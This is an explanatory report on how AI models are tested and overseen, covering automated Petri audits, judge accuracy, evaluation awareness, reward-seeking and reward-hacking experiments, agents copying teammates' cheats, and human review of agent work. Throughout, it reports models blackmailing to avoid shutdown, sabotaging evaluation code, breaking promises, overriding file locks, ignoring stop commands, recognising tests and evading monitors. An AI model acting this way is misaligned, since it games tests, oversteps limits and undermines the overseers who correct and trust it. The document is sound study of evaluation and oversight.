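The people in charge of post-training can read the constitution, the grader's instructions and the final scores. They can also read samples of the data, but samples often miss rare flaws. If one example in a thousand is flawed, someone who reads 100 at random has about a 90% chance of seeing none. They would need to read about 3,000 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and even then they might not recognize the flaw, because a single mention of a goblin looks like a joke.

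Talking to the finished model may not reveal the problem either. Anthropic trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models, as practice for AI auditors, and reports that testers who could only question the model did not uncover this.

OpenAI learned of the goblins in its models' answers because users and employees kept seeing them. Codex then compared answers with and without the creatures, and the comparison suggested that the reward was the cause. Once the researchers knew what to look for, they also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons in the training data, though most mentions of frogs turned out to be legitimate.

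## Models that test the next model

OpenAI learned about the goblins because people kept seeing them in everyday use. Companies test a new model before release because they can't wait for users to discover whether it will lie to them or help someone build a weapon. Testing by hand is slow, so other models now write much of the test material, play the user, run the tests and grade the results.

### An audit with Petri

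Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for such tests, in October 2025. Before that, researchers who wondered whether a model would blackmail someone to avoid a shutdown had to invent a company, write its emails, build its software tools, run the model, read the transcripts and add up the results. Petri automates all these steps. People supply the question and a short description of the scenario, then revise the description after seeing the results.

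*Inspect Petri*, Meridian Labs' manual for the current version of the tool, describes more than 170 ready-made scenarios. One is a paragraph that sets up a test of whether a model, called the target, will support the destructive plans of a user who is near the start of a manic episode and doesn't realize it. From that paragraph, a second model, the auditor, invents the user, writes the target's background instructions and plays the user in a conversation of up to 30 turns. If the target tries to search the web or open a file, the auditor makes up the result. If the target resists, the auditor can return to an earlier point and try something else.

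A third model, the judge, then reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on 38 traits, such as flattering the user unprompted or doing something dangerous. It cites particular messages to justify each score. A full run takes a few hours, and researchers use the scores to find the transcripts worth reading.

People still do much of the work on scenarios. For Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), staff revised the existing scenarios by hand and added 70. This seems sensible for now, since agents designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful.

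Scenarios that an auditor improvises often look artificial. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) measured how often a model rates a Petri transcript as more realistic than one from real use. The model picked the coding audit in 4.6% of comparisons, where 50% would mean that it couldn't tell the two apart. Giving the auditor real instructions, tools and code to work from raised the figure to 32.8%.

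In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) let the auditor take over real coding sessions partway through. In their comparison, the continued sessions had a win rate of 42%, compared with 43% for the original sessions and 29% for audits built from scratch.

### Comparing the judge with a person

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan et al., 2026) compared Petri's grades with a person's for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. One of the researchers rated 65 transcripts on the same scale as Petri's judge.

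With Claude Opus 5 as the judge and Petri's default method, which scores every trait at once, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.76 out of a possible 1. The judge's scores differed from the person's by about two points on average and tended to be about one point too low. When the judge scored one trait at a time, the correlation rose to 0.82 and most of the tendency to score low disappeared. An older judge, GPT-5.4, reached only 0.16 with the default method.

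These figures probably overstate the accuracy of the better judges. The person rated each transcript while looking at the judges' anonymized scores and reasons, which would tend to bring the person's ratings closer to the judges'. The sample included only transcripts that at least one judge had flagged, so the comparison can't show how often all the judges miss a model that has recognized a test. Evaluation awareness is also easier to grade than most traits, because the judge only has to find where the model states its suspicion.

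### Answer keys and questions of conduct

Many tests of ability don't need a model to judge the answers, because a program can check the code or compare the answer with a key. Using AI to run these tests adds little doubt about the scores, since anyone can repeat the check and should get the same result.

*Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026) describes a system for analyzing brain scans. Its developers checked 272 automated grades by hand. They confirmed all 27 grades for picking the right tool or matching an answer key, and 234 of the 245 grades for how well the evidence supported an answer. The difference is in the expected direction but proves little. If the first group had the same 4.5% error rate as the second, a sample of 27 would still contain no errors more than a quarter of the time.

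People may disagree about how a model should behave. In some Petri scenarios, the target model works as an agent in a fictional company and finds evidence of wrongdoing while summarizing documents. Several models tried to report it to outsiders without being told to. Anthropic thinks this could in principle prevent serious harm, but considers it generally inappropriate for current models, which often see only part of the situation. Some models even tried to report a company for dumping clean water into the ocean. To grade such a transcript, a judge has to apply somebody's view of when an AI should bypass its user, and a company with a different view would want a different score.

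The choice of judge can reverse a result. *When Do Agents Help?* (2026) compares ways of matching classical texts with their translations, using three AI judges to count serious errors. Two of them counted fewer errors when an agent did the matching than when a model did it in a single step (6 against 18 for MiMo, and 10 against 20 for GLM). The third, Luna, counted more errors with the agent (59 against 35).

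A narrower question leaves less to the judge's discretion. In one of Lim and Neo's scenarios, the agent needs to edit a file and finds it locked. The judge only has to decide whether the agent tried to unlock the file or write the protected content another way. Kimi K3 kept doing this even after written project instructions prohibited it, while GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped completely. Lim and Neo also had a judge rate, from 1 to 10, how far each model generally went beyond its instructions. The three models averaged between 1.38 and 1.53, so anyone who saw only these scores would have had little reason to look more closely at Kimi K3.

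The general score also depended more on the scenario than on the model. Anthropic warns that Petri's scores mean little in absolute terms for the same reason. A model's deception score depends on how many scenarios give it a reason to deceive, and that number is largely arbitrary.

### Claude repairs its own tests

Even a test with an answer key depends on the software that runs it. In the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic said it had used the model extensively to debug the software for the model's own evaluations, analyze the results and fix problems under time pressure. The company acknowledged that a misaligned model, meaning one with goals its developers didn't intend, "could influence the very infrastructure designed to measure its capabilities".

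Anthropic didn't consider the risk significant. It argued that its training methods were unlikely to produce a model with coherent dangerous goals, and that it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. The second argument is circular to the extent that the evidence came from tests Opus 4.6 had helped repair or interpret.

An accidental error could also do damage. Suppose a test of hacking skill crashes whenever an attempt runs long, and a model fixes the crash by counting those attempts as failures. The model being tested will look less dangerous than it is, and the final score won't show why. Anthropic warns that as models improve and schedules stay tight, teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand. In Anthropic's own results, an experimental setup more than doubled Opus 4.6's score on one test of AI research, which shows how much the software around a model matters.

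OpenAI used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex in a similar way and presented this as a milestone.

Deliberate interference has so far appeared in experiments. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes scenarios in which frontier models sabotaged code or mislabeled transcripts to influence what happened later. Since the researchers designed the scenarios to look for failures, the results show that models can behave this way but not how often they do in real work.

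### Testers from the same family

As with Claude's reviews of its own code, related models may share blind spots. If a Claude auditor never tries a certain trick, and a Claude judge rates a certain harmful answer as harmless, the Claude model under test can score well despite a fault. Training can add to the problem. Anthropic has had Claude train models to do better on public tests of failures such as deception and flattery, so models from one family may both train a model for a test and grade its answers.

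Shared blind spots are hard to measure, because a fault that every model misses doesn't appear in the data. Ahlqvist and colleagues found a related problem when they tried to make audits more realistic. Before the auditor acted, a copy of the target model criticized the planned step and suggested how to make it more lifelike. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, this raised the audits' win rate in comparisons with real transcripts from 10% to 26%. When GPT-5.5 was the target, the audits also drifted from what they were supposed to test. GPT-5.5 mentioned the purpose of the test in only 9% of its critiques, compared with 49% for Claude Opus 4.8. Using Opus 4.8 as the critic in GPT-5.5's audits removed most of the drift. GPT-5.5's critiques weakened the test, though nothing suggests that it was trying to escape the test.

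A judge may also rate work more highly when it resembles its own, as models did in Epoch AI's trial on its research tasks. Other evidence from 2026 is weaker. In *iOSWorld* (2026), which tests agents that operate phones, people graded 32 attempts by GPT-5.4 Mini. A Gemini judge agreed with the human grades slightly more than a judge from GPT-5.4 Mini's own family did, but with so few attempts this could be chance. Lim and Neo suspect the opposite effect. Their judge rated the audits of DeepSeek's model about three points less realistic than the others, perhaps because the judge and the auditor came from the same family.

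### Checking the testers

The most direct check is for people to read the transcripts. In Petri 2.0, two auditors each worked through 181 scenarios, producing 362 transcripts for each model. Reading all of one model's transcripts at ten minutes each would take about 60 hours. People usually start with the ones the judge scored as most concerning, which exposes false alarms, but they may never read the transcripts where the judge missed a problem.

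Reading the transcripts can change what staff conclude from a test. When Anthropic made its scenarios more realistic, several models took fewer drastic actions that nobody had requested. Staff read the transcripts and found a likely explanation other than better behavior: the opportunities to misbehave were now less obvious, and some models had missed them.

Researchers can also plant faults and count how many the testers find. This is one of the few ways to measure what testers miss, though it only covers faults that somebody thought to plant. The planted faults also need checking. In *SAGE* (2026), researchers put failures into conversations between users and AI agents, and two people labeled 200 of the agents' turns without knowing where the failures were. The two agreed with each other 97% of the time but with the planted labels only 81% of the time, so a judge that disagreed with the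 planted labels would sometimes have been right.

Using judges from several developers helps reduce bias toward any one developer's models. In the first Petri results, Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked as the lowest-risk model, slightly ahead of GPT-5. With a lead that small, even a mild bias in the tool could affect the ranking. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic used auditors from two companies and judges from three, and Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did about equally well. The models had changed too, so this doesn't show that the earlier result was biased.

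However, adding another judge helps only if that judge is good. Ahlqvist and colleagues found that averaging Opus 5's grades with GPT-5.6 Sol's reduced the typical error from 1.6 points to 1.45 but didn't improve the ranking. Adding GPT-5.4 would probably have made the grades worse.

Outside evaluators can bring different methods and have less reason to want a good result. After the Opus 4.6 disclosure, the AI policy analyst Peter Wildeford called for independent evaluators "with real authority" (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, 2026). Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, to keep the tool independent of any AI company. Anthropic also reports that METR's tests were consistent with its own assessment of how well Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 do AI research. Those results support Anthropic's assessment of the models' ability, but they don't check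 the grades for conduct.

Lim and Neo, who work outside the large companies, did check conduct. They needed only public coding sessions, and their results on Kimi K3 support its developer's report that the model is too quick to act. But like Anthropic, they relied on an AI auditor and AI judges, so weaknesses that models share can still affect evaluations by people independent of the company.

Other outsiders have only the published summary. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it summarized its automated assessment by saying that the level of misaligned behavior was low and similar to that of Opus 4.8. The system card gives the details, but these can also be hard to interpret. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, LessWrong user cheema (2026) examined the card for Mythos 5.2, in which 43% of audit transcripts scored 6 or higher for evaluation awareness.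 An investigator examined the model's internal activity for signs that it had recognized a test and acted on it, and a judge model scored the findings. According to cheema, the card gives little indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse.

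## What a passing test result proves

Even with accurate graders, a good score can be luck. Suppose an experiment loop tries 100 changes to a training program, none of which makes a real difference. The scores still vary because each training run starts from random numbers and the test has a limited number of questions. If the random error has a standard deviation (its typical size) of 0.5 points, the best of the 100 changes will appear to gain about 1.25 points, or 2.5 standard deviations. The loop keeps that change and reports an improvement.

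A rerun usually exposes a gain that came from luck in one training run, because that luck doesn't carry over to the next. A held-out test exposes a different sort of luck, where the change happened to suit the questions in the first test. Teams need both tests because a model from a lucky training run really is better and will do well on new questions too. Only a rerun will show that the change didn't cause the improvement.

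Neither check works if the loop also uses it to choose which changes to keep. If the loop reruns all 100 changes and keeps whichever scores best, the rerun favors lucky results just as the first test did. Agents can also create this problem themselves, as Owen and Bye found when agents repeated nearly identical runs until one scored well.

A lucky record also makes later progress harder to detect. Suppose the best score so far is 1.25 points above the program's true score. A new change with a true gain of 1 point would beat the record only about 31% of the time. *When the Winner's Curse Protects* (2026) describes the error in a measured gain as the new version's luck minus the old version's luck, so a lucky old version makes its replacement look worse. Chandran and colleagues report that Amazon's loop, on its expensive system, kept a new version only if it beat the best one by a set margin.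 A margin filters out small lucky gains, but it makes a lucky record even harder to beat.

### How much of a gain to believe

Statisticians allow for luck by shrinking the observed gain:

expected true gain = observed gain × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here τ (tau) is the standard deviation of the true gains among all the changes the loop might try, and σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the random error in a score. If τ is 0.25 points and σ is 0.5, the fraction is 0.0625 / 0.3125, or one fifth. An observed gain of 1.25 points then implies an expected true gain of 0.25. Averaging four runs of each change halves σ and raises the fraction to one half. With 100 useless changes, τ is zero, so the expected true gain is zero however good the best score is.

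A team can estimate both numbers from its own records. Repeated runs of one version give σ. The variance of the scores across different changes is τ² + σ², so subtracting σ² leaves τ².

The formula assumes that true gains follow a bell curve centered on zero. If most changes do harm, which is common when agents try hundreds of ideas, the true gain is probably smaller than the formula's estimate. If nearly all changes do nothing and a very few help enormously, the formula shrinks the estimate for a real breakthrough too much. In that case a rerun is a better guide, and it's worth the money for such an important result.

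### Cheating survives a rerun

These corrections don't help with reward hacking, because a program that returns a test's expected answers without computing them will get the same high score every time.

Current models routinely do this. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* gives the examples of writing expected answers into code, training on the test set and playing down problems. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) notes that reward hacks have become more sophisticated as models have improved, and that some have caused real-world incidents.

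A held-out test catches a program that memorized answers, because the test has different correct answers, but it may miss a trick that works on every test of the same kind. For example, if a grader gives higher scores to confident answers, a model that has learned to sound confident will also do well on new questions scored by that grader.

### Three thousand clean tests

When testing for dangerous behavior, a company hopes to see no failures at all. Suppose a model fails in a share p of its uses. The chance that n independent tests all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives a simple rule:

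95% upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3 / n

If a model's true failure rate were above 0.1%, it would pass 3,000 tests without a failure less than 5% of the time. A clean result on 3,000 tests therefore supports an upper bound of 0.1%, which still allows up to 1,000 failures in a million uses. To lower the bound to one in a million, the company would need about three million clean tests.

A failure rate of 0.1% matters at the scale at which companies use their own models. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at once in August 2026. If each finished ten tasks a day, 0.1% would mean 300 failures a day.

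Real tests are rarely independent. Petri 2.0 produced 362 transcripts for each model from only 181 scenarios. If all 362 showed no failure and were independent, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 0.8%. If the two transcripts from each scenario always had the same result, they would count as only 181 tests, and the bound would be about 1.7%. If the judge also missed half of the failures, the bound would double again.

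A 0% failure rate means little without the number of trials, as with GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorized target. OpenAI designed the test after an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its production safeguards, went beyond the target in 48% of cases, and Astra did so in 0%. That is a large improvement, but 30 trials without a failure would still be consistent with a true failure rate of up to 10%, and 300 with a rate of up to 1%. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

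The rule also assumes that test conditions match real use, and running more tests can't fix a mismatch. Users make requests that no tester thought of. Attackers search for the rare request that works, so their requests cause failures far more often than a random sample would. OpenAI tries to narrow the gap by simulating deployment with its own internal coding traffic, though its staff's requests may differ from the public's.

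### When the model recognizes the test

Conditions can also differ because the model realizes it is being tested. Apollo Research, which had early access to GPT-6 Astra, found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples when the model was reasoning at length, according to the news site Forkast. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior in its tests "do not provide substantial evidence" about whether the model was aligned, the AI newsletter Transformer reports. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reported more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra (for a detailed review of the card, see Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026).

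A 41% recognition rate wouldn't weaken the evidence much by itself. If models recognized tests at random, testers could discard those tests. Of 3,000 clean tests, about 1,770 would remain, and the bound would rise only from 0.10% to 0.17%.

But models probably recognize some tests more easily than others. A scenario that gives a model an easy chance to do something terrible tends to look staged, so the model may recognize exactly the tests that matter most. Testers also can't tell for certain which tests to throw out, because they mostly rely on the model mentioning its suspicion in its written reasoning. Transformer points out that Astra puts less into words than its predecessors did, so its true recognition rate may be higher than 41%.

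A model may also recognize a test and behave as it would have anyway. To find out, researchers have to change what the model believes about its grader and see whether its behavior changes.

### Doing what the grader wants

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) ran that experiment at Apollo Research and OpenAI and reported it in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it bases its behavior on what it believes the grader rewards. Reward-seeking and reward hacking can occur separately. A model may skip difficult tests out of habit, without considering a grader at all. A reward-seeking model may also behave well as long as it believes the grader rewards good behavior.

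The researchers couldn't just state the grader's wishes in a prompt, because a capable model may suspect a trap. Instead they trained the belief into the model with invented papers, news articles and textbooks. One copy of the model read that graders reward list comprehensions (a compact way to write a loop in Python) while users prefer ordinary for-loops. Another copy read the reverse. Both copies then did the same programming tasks, and the researchers compared how often they used comprehensions:

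grader gap = share of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − share when the user prefers them

Both copies had read about both styles, so familiarity alone shouldn't produce a gap. A large positive gap means the model agrees with the grader.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favor grew during reinforcement learning. The corresponding gap changed comparatively little when the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU regulation. Training had therefore made the model more responsive to graders in particular, not to authority in general.

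The same happened with honesty. In one test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then can't finish the job without it. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finished tasks, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. A tester who saw only the results for the grader that rewards honesty would have thought the late version more honest than the early one.

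The method also gave sensible results on models whose preferences the researchers already knew. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, their shorter account, describes three models trained to please the user, the grader and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short Python tasks, each sided with the party it had learned to please. The gap was 86 points in a model that Redwood Research had trained to reward hack, compared with 33 in the unmodified model.

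The o3 results come from an old model without the safety training that a released model gets, so the percentages don't apply to current products. Newer models show some sign of the same thing. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a detector reading Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity picked up awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, though a model can be aware of a grader without acting on it.

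More varied training may make the problem worse. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of compute, greater variety favors strategies that work in every task. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis from a toy model. For example, working out what the grader wants helps a model in every programming exercise, whereas a trick that exploits one exercise helps only in that one. Developers normally add variety to stop models from learning narrow tricks, but if the prediction holds, that variety also encourages models to work out what the grader wants.

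### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents in research loops often read one another's work, but a test of a single agent leaves this out. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on the effect of this exposure, using six frontier models and about 20,000 agents.

Each agent got a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so no correct program could pass them all. The instructions prohibited tampering with the tests or writing code for particular test inputs, and required the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task. Honest agents either failed the faulty test or reported it, while cheating agents wrote code to produce the wrong answer it required.

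When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that listed each teammate's code and marked it as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

A third of the agents in teams cheated even while the file was still empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions stating that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Single agents who read that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, compared with 4 of 68 for agents in teams who didn't read it.

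Among the other models, with one accepted cheat in the file, GPT-4.1's rate rose from 9% to 86% and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, though by the 3/n rule its true rate could still be as high as about 3.6%.

Catching a cheat didn't reliably stop it from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the file also cheated. Whatever the label, the file still contained working code that passed the faulty test. Warnings from honest agents worked much better if they came before acceptance. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82% if the system had already accepted it.

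In the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the latest unlabeled code of six neighbors. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When planted honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12%. But none of 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

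Vaid's experiments show that a model can cheat rarely when alone and almost always after reading a teammate's file. Anthropic's nine agents also shared their work, so testing agents that read each other's files is realistic. But the 94% figure doesn't estimate how often agents cheat on real research tasks, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and an honest agent had no way of getting its code accepted. Real tasks usually have an honest solution, though agents won't always find it.

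### Evidence that is harder to fool

Vaid recommends that a system accept code only after it passes hidden tests. This would have stopped the cheats in these experiments, as long as the hidden tests didn't repeat the faulty answer. But hidden tests become less reliable with use. Each time a team picks a version by its hidden score, the choice partly reflects luck and reveals some information about the test. Agents have already extracted correct labels from a scoring service by resubmitting answers. Hiding the questions also doesn't prevent a model from recognizing that it is in a test.

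Replication by another team can rule out a fault in the first team's software. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 4, 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the reward-seeking experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect didn't appear. This is evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking, but it doesn't refute the result for o3, which was trained differently. Learning why the results differ would require running the same code on the saved versions of both models, and outsiders would need OpenAI's help to do that. Vaid mentions a similar disagreement, in which another team found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' hacks far more often than GPT-5.5, while in Vaid's experiments the Claude model was the one that never cheated.

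Testing throughout training, which Højmark and colleagues recommend, can reveal changes that the finished model's scores would not show, such as those between the early and late versions of o3. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) finds that a model's behavior before reinforcement learning is a good guide to which behaviors will appear later, but that their frequency can change dramatically. The Beam team got better predictions with a formula adapted from population genetics, in which each batch of training pushes a behavior in proportion to how common it is, multiplied by how much more reward than average it earns. The team used such predictions to adjust the rewards and suppress habits such as needless formatting.

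Early tests can still miss a rare behavior. One that occurs once in 10,000 attempts has only about a 26% chance of showing up in 3,000 tests, and if it earns a high reward, training can then make it common. Hu and colleagues try to limit this during training by confining what a model learns from detected hacks to a separate set of weights, which they delete afterwards. This prevented even some hacks that the detectors had missed, but so far only in small models with simple detectors.

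Monitoring after release provides the right conditions because the users and tasks are real. Companies can start monitoring earlier, during internal use. For Astra, OpenAI required the model to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it, then monitored everything it did, including its written reasoning. A million monitored uses without a failure would lower the upper bound on the failure rate to three in a million.

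That figure covers only failures the monitor would catch, and in some of OpenAI's tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better at evading monitors. Monitoring also finds failures only after they have affected someone. The count restarts with each model, sometimes before the company has learned much from the last one, as happened with the goblins.

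## How well people check work done by AI

However good the tests are, a person eventually has to review an agent's work and accept or reject it. They can do this before each action, during the work or after it. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) mixed these approaches, and they watched more or less closely depending on the risk, the importance of the task, their trust in the agent and how rushed they were.

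Suppose an agent has the job of freeing disk space on a training cluster.

| Form of oversight | What the person knows | What a mistake costs |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each step | The next command, such as deleting a folder, but often not the plan behind it | A needless refusal costs a little time; a wrong approval can destroy data for good |
| Stepping in when something looks wrong | A running record of the work, if they are watching | Whatever the agent does before they notice |
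| Approving only the outcome | The finished result, the test scores and the agent's own account | A needless rejection wastes the whole job; a wrong approval passes the fault on to later work |

As people gain experience, they tend to stop approving each step. Experienced users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let it run longer but interrupt it more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users interrupt in 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. So experienced users still pay attention, but the figures don't show whether they interrupt at the right moments.

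Human intervention also works only if the agent stops in time. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and continued after she told it to stop.

### Clicking yes

Psychologists who study pilots and plant operators have long known that people check a machine less carefully when it has usually been right. They overlook faults that the machine doesn't flag, and sometimes follow its advice against the evidence in front of them. This is called automation bias.

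Users approve 97% of the permission requests that Claude Code makes, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That doesn't prove they are careless, because if one request in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of them.

Anthropic tested whether people notice a dangerous command. It hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

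An automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers refused only six of the commands it allowed, so adding human approval to the check would have raised the number blocked to just 943.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default, but didn't report how often the check blocked harmless commands in the study. The testers also weren't risking their own code. An engineer working on a live training cluster would probably be more careful, though mistakes there could also do more damage. Inside Anthropic, the check stopped Claude from killing processes across about two thousand parts of a cluster and from deleting training jobs running on hundreds of chips.

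People did much better in Yan's experiment, in which 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of this overreach. It probably helped that the approval requests were in plain language, that there were at most 18 of them, and that more than a third of the actions were overreach.

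In a second group, a model handled routine actions and referred the rest to the person. It referred all seven overreach actions, but people blocked only 53.9% of them and approved the rest.

A third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for kinds of action such as spending money. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who approved every action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the overreach they were asked about. Yet they felt about as much in control as the other groups. Yan assigned some of the third group separately, after the first round of recruitment, so the comparison isn't fully randomized.

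*Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that designers treat repeated approval as possible fatigue rather than as a preference. One remedy is to ask people less often, about larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of single commands. Some of those rejections will be matters of taste, but at least people are reading the plans. Cursor, which makes another coding tool, reports that its automated mode interrupts the user in only about 7% of chats. An engineer described in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* leaves three or four sessions running and checks on them when necessary, but goes back to manual approval for work that affects other teams.

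### Three minutes for each change

Code review is a small-scale example of approving the outcome, since the reviewer sees a finished change and decides whether to accept it. A reviewer with eight hours has 24 minutes per change if there are 20 changes, but only three minutes if there are 160.

Human review has become this kind of bottleneck at Anthropic. The company measured its eightfold rise in merged code in lines rather than changes, so its reviewers may be under less pressure than those in the example. But three minutes is too short to find some kinds of bug. A developer interviewed for *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) said of race conditions, which are faults that appear only when parts of a program happen to run in a certain order, "In three minutes, you're never going to find that."

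In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes at a software company that set out to double its engineers' output with AI. Between January 2024 and April 2026, the number of changes rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled.

The typical change also grew, from 35 lines to 61. A reviewer who spends 24 minutes on the smaller change has about 41 seconds per line, while one who spends three minutes on the larger change has about three seconds per line.

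The company mostly coped by having people review less. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a person commented on in writing fell from 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Automated review rose from about 19% of changes to 84%.

Surprisingly, there was no obvious drop in code quality. The share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Automated reviewers may have made up for the missing human attention, or the earlier human reviews may not have been catching much. However, He and colleagues warn that their measures miss many defects and don't capture how hard the code will be to maintain.

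Public code shows a similar shift from human to automated review. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that 61% of 33,596 agent-written changes on GitHub got no review. In projects that had changes from both agents and people, the agents' changes got reviews slightly more often than the people's (71% against 65%). Of the reviewed changes in those projects, people alone reviewed 8% of the agents' and 25% of the people's. About a quarter of the human comments on agents' changes were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a test, rather than assessments of the code.

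In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, most reported lower initial trust in AI-written code than in human-written code. Reviewers can be thorough when they do engage. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that they went through 11.8% more rounds of discussion on AI-written code than on human-written code. Lack of time to check the code seems to be a bigger problem than too much trust in it.

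### When an AI reviewer helps

An AI can point out likely bugs to reviewers who are short of time, but the results of an early experiment were discouraging. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, had 29 developers do 72 reviews of programs with planted faults. Developers who started from a review by GPT-4 kept 89% of the issues it had raised and mostly looked at the parts of the code it had pointed to. They found more minor problems than developers working alone, but did not find a greater number of serious ones.

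The developers also saved no time, even when Tufano and colleagues gave them a supposedly automated review that correctly listed every planted fault, because they still had to check each comment against the code.

AI reviewers are far better now. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested them on 1,000 code changes from public projects, each containing a bug that people later confirmed. Claude Opus 5 listed the bug among its top five comments 71.9% of the time, up from 47.7% for Opus 4.6 five months earlier. It found 64.2% of the bugs that people had discovered only after the change was merged, which is good evidence that AI can find bugs that the usual checks miss. On private code from a large company, however, agents' scores fell by up to 25.5%, partly because more of the bugs required knowledge of the rest of the project. An AI company's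 training code is presumably more like this private code than like the public projects.

The benchmark counts bugs found but not false alarms. Five comments on each of 160 changes would give the human reviewer 800 comments to check, or 36 seconds for each in an eight-hour day. An AI reviewer that doesn't comment on most changes would help more. Suppose 8 of the 160 changes have a serious bug, and the AI flags six of them along with 15 good changes. A person who reads only those 21 has about 23 minutes for each, nearly as long as before the volume rose. However, the other two changes with serious bugs go in without a person reading them.

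When an AI reviewer reports no bugs, people may take that as proof that the code is fine. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes small tests in which AI reviewers caught a planted bug between 0% and 100% of the time, depending on how much outside knowledge finding it required. For one function, all five AI reviews raised a side issue about sorting, missed the planted bug and called the code correct. A person who trusted those reviews would have been worse off than with no review.

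Extra AI output can also slow reviewers down. In a randomized trial at Meta, described in *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025), reviews took longer when reviewers saw AI-written fixes for the problems they had raised, because they felt responsible for checking the fixes. Showing the fixes only to the code's author removed the delay.

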